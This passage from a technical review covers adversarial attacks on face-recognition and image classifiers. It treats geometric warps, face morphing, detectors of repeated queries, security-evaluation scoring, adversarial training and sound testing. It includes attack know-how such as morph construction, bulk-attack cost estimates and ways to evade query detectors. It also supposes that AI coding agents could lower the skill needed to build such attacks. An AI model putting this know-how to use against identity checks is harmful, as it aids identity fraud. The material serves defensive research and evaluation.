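The elastic warp exposed identities less often than PGD on all three face models, but Rosberg and colleagues chose the attack strengths partly by eye and didn't match them. The comparison therefore shows that a warp can transfer to this kind of system, but not whether warps transfer less well than pixel changes.

### Watching for similar queries

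An attack that refines one image sends many similar queries, a pattern the operator can try to detect. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of queries and looking for such a series. These defences typically extract features from each new query, compare them with those of earlier queries and raise an alarm when the similarity passes a threshold (*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, 2023).

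Blacklight, the defence by Li and colleagues, stores a short fingerprint of each image, made from coded samples of its pixels. Small changes to the image leave much of the fingerprint intact. Blacklight detected most of the tested attacks after two to six queries, although the attacks needed thousands to succeed. When the system rejected every query that Blacklight flagged, none of the attacks succeeded.

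Attackers can use several accounts, so Blacklight compares queries from all users. It clears its records every day or two to save storage. An attacker could wait for each reset before sending another similar image, but this would delay long searches far more than short ones. At one query per day, ten queries would take ten days and 10,000 would take 27 years.

Li and colleagues also simulated an attacker who received an exact gradient with every query. Blacklight detected all the Carlini-Wagner attacks but only 81% of the PGD attacks. PGD usually needs fewer steps, which may have left fewer similar images for Blacklight to find.

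A detector that checks only similarity can miss attacks and raise false alarms. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that attackers can adjust their changes to stay below the alarm threshold, and that harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar. Frames from a security camera, for example, may look almost identical. For this reason, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second check. An attacker chooses each query using earlier answers, so the model's scores follow a pattern over time that ordinary video frames should lack.

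Their system detected all the attack sequences in its main tests and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless ones. The best earlier system in their comparison detected 97% and wrongly flagged 42%. Even 6% could be a burden, since a service with 10,000 harmless sequences a day would get up to 600 false alarms.

The attacks in these evaluations mainly changed pixel values, so the results may not carry over to warps. A small warp leaves flat areas almost unchanged, so the warped image could be easy to match. Rotating a photograph by several degrees changes most of the local pixel patterns, so the fingerprints of a few randomly rotated copies might have little in common.

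Non-adaptive attacks also give these defences less to detect. The comparisons used by Kim and colleagues don't depend on earlier answers, so the pattern that Lee and colleagues look for shouldn't appear. But the same target photograph appears in all 100 comparisons, and the attacker reuses the same 100 faces for every target. An operator could look for that repetition, but might also flag customers who legitimately search for one person in many photographs.

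Operators can also make each answer less useful to an attacker. Kim and colleagues suggest adding noise to the scores or returning only a decision, although they warn that withholding scores may conflict with European rules on explaining automated decisions. A stricter threshold also makes their attack harder, because it needs at least d·τ² comparison faces, where d is the number of features and τ is the threshold. With 512 features, raising the threshold from 0.34 to 0.5 increases that minimum from about 60 to 128, but it also makes the system reject more genuine users.

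## When does attack speed change the risk to an identity system?

Attack speed changes the risk mainly when an attacker has to alter faces in real time or in very large numbers. In most other settings the attacker can prepare in advance, so stAdv, at 27 seconds per face, poses about the same threat as FLM, at 0.13 seconds.

Dabouei and colleagues distinguish active face recognition systems, which identify people from live images such as those from a surveillance or access-control camera, from passive systems, which use photos that people submit to register their identity. The time limit they discuss applies to the defender. An active system has to decide quickly whether an image is natural, while the operator of a passive system can examine a submitted photo for as long as necessary. They therefore consider passive systems harder to attack, but they expect a successful attack to protect the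 attacker for a long time, because the altered photo stays on file.

The attacker's time depends on the setting in a different way.

| Setting | Time the attacker has | Does 27 s or 0.13 s make a difference? |
|---|---|---|
| One submitted photo | Hours to weeks | No |
| Live camera | Hours to weeks beforehand, none during the check | No |
| Recorded video fed in digitally | Hours or more, if the system's requests are predictable | Rarely |
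| Live video fed in digitally | About 0.03 s per frame | Yes, though neither attack is fast enough as published |
| Many accounts | Depends on the number of accounts and how fast the system accepts submissions | Only in very large numbers |

### Submitted photos

People who submit a photo usually choose when, so a 27-second computation causes no real delay. Assuming a graphics card costs $1 an hour, the computation costs less than a cent. Dabouei and colleagues designed their landmark attacks for passive systems, where speed helps an attacker least.

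An attacker who has time cares more about success than speed. Dabouei and colleagues also tested the attacks on models adversarially trained against pixel changes. Depending on the training method, stAdv succeeded on 34% to 39% of faces, FLM on 54% to 56%, and GFLM, which moves whole features, on 62% to 67%. GFLM takes twice as long as FLM, but someone with a single photo to submit would still choose it for its higher success rate.

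Speed can help an attacker prepare. In eight hours, one graphics card could produce about 1,060 warps with stAdv or 229,000 with FLM, and the attacker could keep whichever warp fooled the most substitute models. The extra warps would help if a few transferred to the target much better than the rest. Dabouei and colleagues didn't test transfer, so we don't know how much the extra warps would help.

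A warped photo also has limited use on an identity document. FLM and GFLM stop a photo from matching the person in it, which could help someone avoid a watchlist or get past a check for duplicate applications. But a warp strong enough to prevent a match with a person's older photos would probably also prevent a match with their face at a passport gate.

### Live cameras

An attack on a live camera needs something physical, such as make-up, glasses or a patch, and the attacker does all the computing beforehand. Kaznacheev and colleagues' search for their forehead patch took 20,000 queries. At an assumed 10 milliseconds per query, that would take a little over three minutes, which may be less time than printing the patch and putting it on.

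Physical details matter more than computing time here. When Kaznacheev and colleagues cut away the lower edge of the patch, just above the eyebrows, its effect almost disappeared, while trimming the top made little difference. So a patch placed slightly too high on the forehead could fail however long the attacker had spent optimising it. Dabouei and colleagues say that heavy make-up or conspicuous accessories may also attract attention.

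### Video fed in digitally

Some attacks bypass the camera. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of an international standard, defines an injection attack as one that replaces the captured image or video before the system extracts facial features. Remote identity checks are vulnerable to these attacks because the camera is usually part of the user's own phone or computer.

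Video at 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each frame. On the machine that Dabouei and colleagues used, FLM took about 0.13 seconds per frame and stAdv took about 27 seconds, long enough to show 815 frames. Adding graphics cards would let the attacker process more frames at once, but each frame would still arrive late. The other person on a video call could mistake FLM's delay for a slow connection, but stAdv's delay would be too long for a conversation.

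Recorded video is less demanding. A five-second clip has 150 frames, which would take stAdv 68 minutes and FLM 19 seconds. If the system always asks for the same movements, such as a smile and a blink, an attacker could prepare the clip the day before with either method. If it chooses the movements at random and allows ten seconds, both methods would be too slow, although FLM would only need to be about twice as fast.

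These estimates assume a new optimisation for every frame, which may be unnecessary. Neighbouring frames of a face are similar, so an attacker might compute one set of landmark movements in advance and apply it throughout the video. Each frame would then need landmark detection and a spline warp, but no gradient computation. Dabouei and colleagues tested only still photos, so it isn't clear whether a reused warp would keep working as the head turned.

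Most injection attacks also have a different aim. Under the ISO/IEC draft, an attacker who wants to pass as a particular person must inject a sample that looks natural to any attack detector, passes the quality checks and matches that person's reference photo. FLM and GFLM aren't designed to produce such a match. For video calls with a human operator, the draft describes live face swapping with a model trained in advance. The model has to run quickly during the call, but training it can take as long as necessary.

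### A million faces

The published timings give a simple estimate for bulk attacks:

stAdv: 1,000,000 × 27.177 s ÷ 3,600 ≈ 7,550 GPU-hours

FLM: 1,000,000 × 0.126 s ÷ 3,600 = 35 GPU-hours

Processing a million faces on one GPU would take 315 days with stAdv and a day and a half with FLM. At $1 an hour, that would cost $7,550 with stAdv and $35 with FLM. For 1,000 faces, stAdv would take seven and a half hours and FLM about two minutes, so an attacker could prepare a fairly large fraud overnight even with the slower method.

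The estimate covers only the computation. For each fraudulent account, an attacker also needs a photo, a name, documents and usually a separate session. If each session took two minutes, a million of them would take 33,000 hours, more than four times as long as stAdv's computation. One card running stAdv could produce warped faces fast enough for four sessions at once, so the sessions would limit the attack more than the optimiser.

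Speed matters more when the attacker already has the photos and can upload them automatically. To upload ten altered photos per second, the attacker would need 272 graphics cards with stAdv but only two with FLM. A photo-sharing app that altered a million of its users' pictures a day to defeat face search would need 315 cards with stAdv and two with FLM. That difference could decide whether anyone offered such a service.

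The estimate also assumes that every warped face fools the system, although GFLM usually failed against systems that compare two photos. If only 10% of warped faces succeeded, a million successes would take ten million attempts, or 75,500 GPU-hours with stAdv and 350 with FLM. Newer cards and batching would lower all the GPU-hour figures, though not necessarily by the same factor for both attacks.

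### How security evaluations score time

Evaluators describe the difficulty of an attack by its attack potential. Busch (2024) defines this as how capable someone is of attacking a product, taking into account their knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. The methodology of the Common Criteria (2022), an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, uses five factors:

- the time needed to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out
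- the attacker's general technical expertise
- knowledge of the particular product, from public information to closely guarded secrets
- the window of opportunity, meaning how much access to the product the attack needs
- the equipment

The shortest time band is "less than one day". stAdv could warp about 3,200 faces in one day of computing, so the choice of optimiser does not change the score for a single face.

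The factors can partly replace one another. An attacker could finish a slow computation sooner by using more computers, but the Common Criteria classify hundreds of PCs linked over the internet as specialised equipment, so some of the difficulty moves from the time score to the equipment score.

Evaluators can treat an attack as impossible to complete if it takes longer than the window of opportunity allows. One example in the Common Criteria is a key that changes every week when the attack takes two weeks. By the same reasoning, an attack that needs 27 seconds of computation per frame would be infeasible on a live call, but a fast enough attack would become feasible.

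ISO/IEC's *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020) applies the Common Criteria to detecting presentation attacks, in which someone shows a mask, photo or other object to the sensor. A working group has drafted a replacement, according to StandICT.eu's *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems Part 3*. A warped image file falls under these rules only if the attacker prints it or shows it on a screen.

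The injection-attack draft fits warped files better. It lists seven factors, adding access to the victim's biometric data and the degree of human scrutiny. Evaluators score each factor once for discovery (creating the attack and showing that it works) and once for exploitation (repeating it under real conditions). CEN, the European standards body, has a similar working draft that also rates time and expertise over two phases.

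In the ISO/IEC draft, a total of 0 to 9 points gets no rating, 10 to 19 is Basic, 20 to 29 Enhanced Basic, 30 to 39 Moderate and 40 or more High. A low total means the attack is easy, so the weakness is more serious.

Suppose an expert spends two weeks developing a warping attack on a public model, after which a less skilled person can use it. The final system has unknown settings, so the attack needs some tuning. Evaluators might then give these points:

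| Factor | Discovery | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time: two weeks, then under an hour | 6 | 0 |
| Expertise: expert, then proficient | 5 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product: public | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment: standard | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the product: easy, then moderate | 0 | 2 |
| Access to biometric data: easy | 0 | 0 |
| Human scrutiny: none | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 4 |

The attack scores 15 points, a Basic rating, whether it uses stAdv or FLM. The draft adds no points for time under an hour, and stAdv can warp 132 faces in an hour.

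The rating can change if evaluators count the time a bulk attack takes. The next table keeps the other points the same and assumes one graphics card running continuously.

| Faces | stAdv time | stAdv score | FLM time | FLM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 seconds | 15, Basic | 0.13 seconds | 15, Basic |
| 1,000 | 7.5 hours | 18, Basic | 2 minutes | 15, Basic |
| 1,000,000 | 315 days | 25, Enhanced Basic | 35 hours | 19, Basic |

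Attacking a million faces would therefore move stAdv into a higher band. But none of the seven factors counts the number of people affected, and exploitation normally means repeating the attack, but not a million times. So the score can fail to reflect the setting where the faster optimiser helps most.

Access to the model matters more in this example. If the attack required critical information about the product, such as closely guarded model weights, discovery would score six more points and the total would rise from 15 to 21.

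A change in an attack's rating doesn't always change an evaluation's outcome. Under the draft, a product fails if an attack rated at or below the level of the evaluation succeeds against it. A product evaluated at the Substantial level can still pass if only a High-rated attack succeeds, and evaluators record the weakness as a residual risk. A faster attack would turn this pass into a fail if it lowered the score from 40 to 39, but not if it lowered it from 25 to 19.

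The points are partly a matter of judgement. The Common Criteria describe their example values as not mathematically proven and allow adjustments for different technologies. The ISO/IEC draft dates from April 2025, and its tables may change before publication.

### Face morphing never needed a fast optimiser

Face morphing combines photos of two people into one image that can match both of them. Like FLM, the traditional method moves facial landmarks and warps the rest of the face to fit. But it finds the new landmark positions by averaging those of the two faces, so it doesn't need a gradient search.

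If a landmark is at position a in one photo and b in the other, its position in the morph is:

p = (1 − α) · a + α · b

With α at 0.5, an eye corner at (60, 80) in one photo and (66, 78) in the other moves to (63, 79). Software divides each face into triangles with landmarks at the corners, then uses an affine warp to fit each triangle to its new shape. It then blends the brightness and colour of the two aligned faces in the same proportions. None of these steps requires access to a recognition model.

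Simple geometry shows why one image can match two people. If two unrelated faces were at right angles in a recognition model's feature space, a direction halfway between them would have a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, to each. That is well above the threshold of about 0.34 that Kim and colleagues consider typical. Blending two photos doesn't exactly average their features, so real similarities will often be lower, but they can fall well below 0.71 and still exceed the threshold.

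An applicant who gets a morph onto a passport can share the passport with the other person whose face is in the morph. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, Ngan and Grother (2025) note that people can make morphs with phone apps and desktop programs and little technical expertise. On the ISO/IEC draft's scale, making a morph could score close to zero for time, expertise and equipment, although the attacker still needs a partner with a similar enough face.

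Criminals have used morphed passports. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites a Slovenian police official's report of more than 40 morphing cases detected in Slovenia between 2020 and November 2022. According to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving*, several passengers with morphed passports got through automated gates before a Polish border guard caught one of them. The passengers wanted to seek refugee status in Canada and had paid 15,000 to 30,000 euros each. At those prices, saving 27 seconds of computation makes no practical difference to the seller.

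People often miss morphs too. In a study that David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde presented in May 2026, untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of equal blends of two faces as photos of the fraudster. Telling them about morphing improved their performance by only 10%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. Other studies found that professional experience gave no advantage.

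### How well detectors catch morphs

Single-image detectors look for traces of morphing in one photo. Differential detectors compare it with a second photo known to be genuine, such as one taken at the border. In August 2025, NIST summarised the best results for each:

| Detector | Morphs caught |
|---|---|
| Single-image, trained on the same morphing software | Up to 100%, with 1% false alarms |
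| Single-image, unfamiliar software | Can be well below 40% |
| Differential, across different software | 72% to 90% |

A passport office usually can't know which program an applicant used, so the first row is a best case. Differential detectors work better when the program is unknown because they compare identities and depend less on traces left by particular software. But they need a trustworthy second photo, which a first-time applicant may not have on file.

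In May 2026, a leading differential detector caught about 72% of morphs and falsely flagged 1 in 100 genuine photos, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. At a border with 10,000 travellers a day, one of them using a morph, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms and have about a 72% chance of catching the morph. NIST's Mei Ngan suggested running detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards.

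NIST's *FATE MORPH* benchmark, last updated in January 2026, compares detectors at a stricter setting of three false alarms per 1,000 genuine photos. That would reduce the 100 daily alarms to about 30, but stricter settings also let more morphs through.

Ngan's 2026 results showed that leading developers' face recognition systems had become much less likely to miss genuine matches over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all. This may be partly because a good system has to accept large differences between photos of the same person, and the differences between a morph and a genuine photo can look similar.

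ISO/IEC has a separate measure called Morphing Attack Potential. It counts how many photos of the two people match the morph, and on how many recognition systems. Despite the similar name, it measures how well a morph works, not how much time or skill it took to make.

### Faster diffusion morphs

Newer morphs use generative AI. Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology told the May 2026 workshop that morphing had moved from landmark warping to diffusion models. Landmark morphs can leave visible flaws around the edges of facial features, and attackers can only partly clean them up. Diffusion morphs can avoid those flaws and were the hardest to detect in Raja's tests. Biometric Update reports that NIST has added two diffusion methods to its evaluation.

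Speed matters again with diffusion models because they build an image through repeated passes. Blasingame and Liu's *Fast-DiM* (2023) reduced the number of passes needed to make a morph. This helps researchers who need thousands of examples to train a detector, and would help anyone producing morphs in bulk. A morph that takes several minutes is still fast enough for a passport applicant.

Diffusion therefore mainly changes the quality of a morph and how easily a detector recognises it. A detector trained on landmark morphs may miss diffusion morphs even if each one takes a long time to make. Some generative methods also optimise the morph against a recognition model so that it matches both people more closely, although landmark morphs were already getting through passport gates without this step.

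### Do real attackers compute gradients?

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese et al., 2022) argues that adversarial machine-learning research pays too much attention to methods that attackers seldom use. The known passport cases fit this view. They involved morphs, which anyone can make with widely available software, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the sellers optimised them against a model.

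The ISO/IEC draft is consistent with this. Its examples of injected images include replays, edited photos, morphs, deepfake videos and synthetic faces, but images optimised with a model's gradients aren't listed separately. However, edited photos could include warped ones, and the examples come from a survey of research rather than a count of crimes.

We can't tell from known cases how rare gradient attacks are. Ngan and Grother write that even the prevalence of morphs is unknown, and that officials found the confirmed cases through ordinary border and immigration checks. If a subtle warp causes a failed match, officials could easily blame a bad photo or an ageing face. Investigators are more likely to recognise a shared passport, because two people eventually try to use it.

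*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) calls adversarial attacks the most dangerous threat to face verification and points to the rapid growth in published papers. That growth shows that researchers are interested in these attacks, but it doesn't show what criminals do. The survey also acknowledges that attackers may lack full access to a real system's model, because developers seldom release its parameters.

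Lack of access to the target's gradients doesn't always prevent an attack, since the forehead patch and Kim and colleagues' attack on Amazon's service both worked without them. Kaznacheev and colleagues designed their patch from scores alone, although they could have used a public model's gradients. These attacks support part of Apruzzese and colleagues' argument, but researchers carried out both, so they don't show what criminals do.

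The distinction also matters less once someone packages a method as software. A person who uses a generative morphing tool may run thousands of gradient calculations without knowing what a gradient is. FLM's code is public, so an attacker doesn't have to write it from scratch.

AI coding agents could make attacks even easier by installing old research code, fixing it and adapting it to a new model. In the earlier scoring example, two weeks of expert work accounted for the discovery score of 11, out of a total of 15. If an agent allowed a proficient user to do the same work in less than a day, the discovery score would fall to 3 and the total to 7. The attack would drop from Basic to no rating, a much larger change than replacing stAdv with FLM.

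That reduction is an assumption. Measuring it properly would require giving people of different skill levels the same task, with and without an agent, and timing how long they took to produce a working attack. The test would also need a realistic target, because an agent can write software but can't give its user another login attempt, the weights of a private model, or a way to submit an altered file to an office that takes every applicant's photo itself.

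## What does attack speed change for defenders and testers?

Slow attacks cause more trouble for defenders than for attackers, because adversarial training needs a new attack for every training image on every pass through the data. Testers attack each test image only once, so they can usually use a slow attack. Their main risk is relying on a fast attack that misses most of a model's errors.

### The cost of adversarial training

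Adversarial training looks for model weights θ that keep the loss low even on the worst version of each image:

min_θ average over training images of [ max L(x_adv, y; θ) ]

In adversarial training, the maximum loss is taken over every change within the attack's limits. The model's weights change after each batch of images, so an attack that fooled it earlier may no longer work, and the developer has to keep generating new ones. Ordinary training needs one gradient evaluation per image, and an attack with K steps adds K more. Hou and colleagues estimate that training with ten-step PGD takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

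The table applies the same count to other attacks, treating a forward pass as half a gradient evaluation. The last column assumes that ordinary training takes one day.

| Attack used in training | Gradient evaluations per image | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 day |
| FGSM | 2 | 2 days |
| FLM, 2.8 steps | 3.8 | 4 days |
| Worst of ten random rotations and shifts | 5.5 | 5.5 days |
| Flow attack, 5 steps | 6 | 6 days |
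| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 11 days |
| Grid of 775 rotations and shifts | 388 | 13 months |
| stAdv, about 575 steps | 576 | 19 months |

The stAdv row uses the earlier estimate of 550 to 600 steps, which could be several times too high. FLM's average comes from an undefended model, and FLM would probably need more steps as training made the model harder to fool.

At the speeds that Dabouei and colleagues measured, attacking each of the 494,000 faces in CASIA-WebFace once would take about 155 days with stAdv and 17 hours with FLM. Training takes many such passes. Zhang and Wang used 100 passes for multi-step pixel attacks and 300 when they included warps, though on much smaller images. At 100 passes, stAdv would take about 43 years and FLM 72 days.

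These totals assume that the graphics card processes one face at a time. Carlini and Wagner got a 10- to 100-fold speedup from batching. The same speedup would cut stAdv's total to between five months and four years, and FLM's to between 17 hours and a week. stAdv might gain less, because its line search needs a different number of trial steps for each image.

### Models trained only on pixel attacks

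The defended models in early tests of geometric attacks had been trained only on pixel attacks, which took far less computation to generate. Xiao and colleagues and Dabouei and colleagues each attacked models trained on FGSM, on PGD, and on attacks prepared for several other models, a method known as ensemble adversarial training. Alaifari and colleagues attacked only models trained on PGD. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

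| Images and source | Pixel attacks | Geometric attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Xiao and colleagues | FGSM 1.5–9.0%, Carlini-Wagner 0.9–4.6% | stAdv 28–50% |
| CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues | FGSM 4.7–22.8%, Carlini-Wagner 7.6–21.4% | stAdv 30–49% |
| Faces, Dabouei and colleagues | FGSM 16–19% | stAdv 34–39%, FLM 54–56%, GFLM 62–67% |
| MNIST, Alaifari and colleagues | PGD 5.8% on both networks | ADef 6.67% and 20.35% |

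stAdv fooled the undefended models on almost every image. Training on pixel attacks gave some protection, but stAdv still succeeded on MNIST several times as often as the pixel attacks did, and the landmark attacks succeeded on more than half of the faces.

However, the attacks had different limits. The pixel attacks had to stay within the budgets the models were trained on, which were 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST and 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10. stAdv had a smoothness penalty but no limit on how far it could bend the image. GFLM had no limit or penalty on movement, which may partly explain why it did best on faces. The only pixel attack in the face experiment was FGSM, which succeeded on 16% to 19% of faces, and a stronger one would probably have succeeded on more.

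It is also unclear which models the attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 targeted. Xiao and colleagues describe testing the defences on examples "generated against model A, B, and C", which could mean the versions without adversarial training. If so, the success rates measure how well attacks carry over to a defended model, and an attacker with access to that model could succeed more often.

Their test of another defence shows how large that difference can be. They blurred each image with a 3 × 3 averaging filter before classifying it. The model then correctly labelled 59% to 80% of stAdv's MNIST examples and 45% to 50% of its CIFAR-10 examples. When they attacked the model and filter together, stAdv again succeeded almost every time.

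ADef's and stAdv's results look very different, partly because the attacks were tested on different networks. ADef succeeded 20.35% of the time on a network with the same layers as one that Xiao and colleagues used. On their network, after PGD training, stAdv succeeded on 28.13% of images, which is much closer. ADef's three-pixel limit on movement could explain some of the remaining gap, as could differences between the two training runs. The attacks' goals should have favored ADef, because it accepted any wrong label while stAdv aimed for a chosen one.

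ADef's success rate also differed by a factor of three between two networks with the same training method and limits. Ranking the attacks would therefore require running them on the same defended model with the same limit on movement, rather than comparing success rates from different papers.

### Why training on pixel attacks sometimes stops warps

Small warps can fall inside a pixel budget. With bilinear sampling, moving a pixel sideways by 0.3 pixels across a sharp black-and-white edge changes its value by 0.3, which is the MNIST budget. A model that resists every pixel change of up to 0.3 would also resist every sideways warp of up to 0.3 pixels. A budget of 8 out of 255 covers a shift of only 0.03 pixels across such an edge, although edges in photographs are usually softer, which leaves room for larger shifts.

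Actual protection exceeds this minimum. Zhang and Wang found that PGD training raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0.1% to 45.6% under warps of up to 0.3 pixels. On SVHN, a PGD-trained model was 76.7% accurate against these warps and 47.9% accurate against PGD itself.

The protection largely disappears when pixels move a long way. Engstrom and colleagues also ran their grid search of rotations and shifts on PGD-trained models. On CIFAR-10, PGD training raised accuracy under this attack only from 2.80% to 6.02%. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy from 26.02% to 1.20%.

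### Training on rotations and shifts

A grid search during training would have taken too much computation, so Engstrom and colleagues instead ran ten randomly rotated and shifted copies of each training image through the model. They then updated the weights using the copy with the highest loss. This takes ten forward passes and one backward pass, and they estimate that it makes training take roughly six times as long.

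They compared this method with plain augmentation, which applies one random transformation to each training image and adds almost no time. The table shows accuracy under the grid search.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |
| Plain augmentation | 95.79% | 58.90% | 32.90% |
| Worst of ten | 97.32% | 69.17% | 52.76% |

On CIFAR-10, plain augmentation accounts for 56 of the 66 percentage points gained, so most of the benefit required almost no extra computation. On ImageNet, it accounts for only 1.5 of the 21 points, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 75.96% to 65.96%, while worst-of-ten training kept that accuracy at 76.14%.

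Defenders can also act after training. Engstrom and colleagues had the model classify several randomly transformed copies of each input and chose the most common answer. Combined with worst-of-ten training, this voting raised accuracy under the grid search to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. But voting requires several passes through the model for each input, and it doesn't always help. It lowered the ordinary MNIST model's accuracy under attack from 26.02% to 18.80%.

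Adding more tries soon stops being worthwhile. Yang and colleagues found that training on the worst of 20 transformations took about three times as long as the worst of ten and improved robustness very little. They got more from adding a second term to the training loss:

L(f(x), y) + λ · D(f(x′), f(x))

D measures how much the model's output changes when a transformed image x′ replaces the original x, and λ sets the weight of that term. On CIFAR-10, training with this penalty and one random transformation per image gave 73.50% accuracy under the grid search. Worst-of-ten training without the penalty gave 71.17% and took more computation. Yang and colleagues chose λ by its results on the test images, which slightly favours their method, although they found a wide range of values worked well.

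Their highest CIFAR-10 result in the main comparison, 78.93%, came from combining a similar penalty with five gradient steps per image. Gradients often fail to find the worst rotation, yet they were good enough to train a more robust model. An attack used for training can miss some errors on each pass because the model will see another attack on the same image later, but a tester who uses the same weak attack has no later pass in which to find them.

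### Training on warps and pixel changes together

Training on warps alone can leave a model open to pixel attacks. Alaifari and colleagues trained two MNIST networks on ADef examples, and PGD then fooled both on 100% of images. ADef still succeeded on 54.16% and 45.07%, far more often than on the PGD-trained networks. One possible reason is that ADef stops as soon as the label changes, while PGD keeps raising the loss within its budget. ADef's examples therefore lie only just past the decision boundary, and training on them may move that boundary very little.

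Zhang and Wang trained a model on geometric and pixel changes at once. Each step of their attack updates the flow field, then warps the image again and updates the pixel changes, so it takes two gradient evaluations. A model trained with both updates from a single evaluation had 23.8% accuracy under a combined attack, compared with 53.1% for the two-stage version.

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255 and warps of up to 0.3 pixels. The second column is the number of gradient evaluations per image multiplied by the number of training passes.

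| Training | Evaluations per training image | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | Warp | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack, 7 steps | 800 | 85.7% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 11.6% |
| Warp, 5 steps | 1,800 | 91.0% | 18.7% | 70.8% | 13.4% |
| Both, 5 steps | 3,300 | 76.4% | 50.4% | 60.2% | 29.6% |
| Both, 1 step | 900 | 92.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% | 53.1% |

The one-step version needs about as much computation as standard PGD training and has the highest accuracy under PGD and under the combined attack, but these accuracy figures probably overstate its robustness. The model's accuracy was 88.7% under FGSM, 64.0% under PGD with 20 steps and 52.7% with 100 steps. Because accuracy kept falling as the attack got stronger, even 52.7% may be too high.

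Another way to save time is to reduce the computation in each attack step. Hou and colleagues do this by reusing calculations from earlier steps, skipping a layer if the relative change in its input is below a threshold. They set the threshold at 0.1 when training started and gradually reduced it to zero over 200 passes. Robust accuracy fell sharply between passes 25 and 50, then recovered almost to the level of ordinary PGD training.

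Hou and colleagues report a saving of up to 70% in arithmetic operations, but the saving in seconds may be smaller. They tested pixel attacks and attacks on graph data, but not warps. Even if the full 70% applied to stAdv, one pass through CASIA-WebFace would still take about 47 days, and switching to a faster attack saves far more time.

FLM is fast enough to use in training, but Dabouei and colleagues didn't train a model on it. It is therefore unknown whether training on landmark attacks would protect a face-recognition model, or how much it would reduce the model's accuracy on unaltered images.

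### How a weak attack misleads a tester

A test can find errors but can't prove that none remain. If an attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak. For example, Engstrom and colleagues attacked two MNIST models with rotations and shifts, and the table shows the accuracy they measured.

| Model | 200 gradient steps | Ten random tries | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
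| Trained against pixel attacks | 81.23% | 51.18% | 1.20% |

A tester who used only the gradient attack would conclude that the second model was slightly more robust and classified four out of five images correctly. The grid search shows that it is much less robust and fails on almost all the images. Ten random tries ranked the two models correctly but still greatly overestimated the accuracy of both.

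Using too few attack steps can also reverse the ranking of two models. Zhang and Wang trained one model with budgets of 8 for pixels and 0.1 for warps, and another with budgets of 4 and 0.3. The first model had higher accuracy under PGD with 20 steps (65.2% against 57.8%) but lower accuracy with 100 steps (54.4% against 57.0%).

Testers usually have time to run a stronger attack, even if it is slower. At the speeds measured on face images, stAdv would need about three days for 10,000 test images, and FLM would need 21 minutes. Three days is reasonable for a final evaluation, but comparing 48 models would take five months. Testing on a random sample of images is a better way to save time than switching to a weaker attack. With 1,000 images, stAdv would take seven and a half hours per model, and the margin of error on the success rate would be at most about three percentage points.

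### What a sound test should report

The benchmark by Cinà and colleagues is a good example for reporting, although it covers only pixel attacks. Their software limits each attack's passes through the model and keeps the smallest successful change the attack finds. Many attack programs instead return the last image they tried, which may not be the best one.

A test report should show how the attack's success rate rises with the number of gradient evaluations or, for a black-box attack, queries. A single final success rate doesn't show whether the attack had stopped improving. If the model's accuracy is still falling at the last point measured, the tester should describe that accuracy as an upper limit on the model's accuracy under attack. The query count should include any queries the attacker used for preparation, and the report should give the time spent training an attack network separately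 from the time per image.

Success also depends on how much the attack may change the image. Cinà and colleagues plot accuracy against the size of the change and compare the area under that curve with the area for the best attack on each image:

score = (box − area for this attack) / (box − area for the best attack)

The box is the area the curve would cover if the attack never succeeded. The best curve uses the smallest successful change that any tested attack found for each image. If the box has an area of 9, the attack's curve 4.5 and the best curve 3, the score is (9 − 4.5) / (9 − 3), or 75%.

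For a warp, the horizontal axis could be the largest displacement in pixels. Zhang and Wang already plot accuracy against this limit for different numbers of steps. Alaifari and colleagues publish the distribution of the largest displacements, so readers can see how ADef would do under a stricter limit than three pixels. An attack that uses a penalty instead of a limit, such as stAdv, can go on the same plot if the tester measures each finished warp and counts it as a success only at limits it satisfies. A displacement limit doesn't guarantee a smooth warp, so the report should also include a measure of roughness.

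No single attack was best on every image in the benchmark, so a tester should run several and count an image as safe only if all of them fail. A geometric test should include a pixel attack, a dense warp, and a grid or random search over rotations and shifts. A face-recognition test should add a landmark attack. The tester should also combine a warp with pixel changes, because the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model kept about 45% accuracy under either alone but only 11.6% under both. If the system blurs or aligns its input, the attack should target the whole system.

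The software needs checking too. Cinà and colleagues found that one library's version of APGD scored about 26%, while the original scored 90.9%. The library restarted the attack five times by default, which used up the allowed passes before it could try smaller changes. A simple check is to remove the limit on the size of the change, since a working attack should then succeed on every image. In this check, one library's version of an attack called BB reached only 38% to 43%. A geometric attack should come close to 100%, because an unlimited warp can fill the picture with the colour of one pixel.

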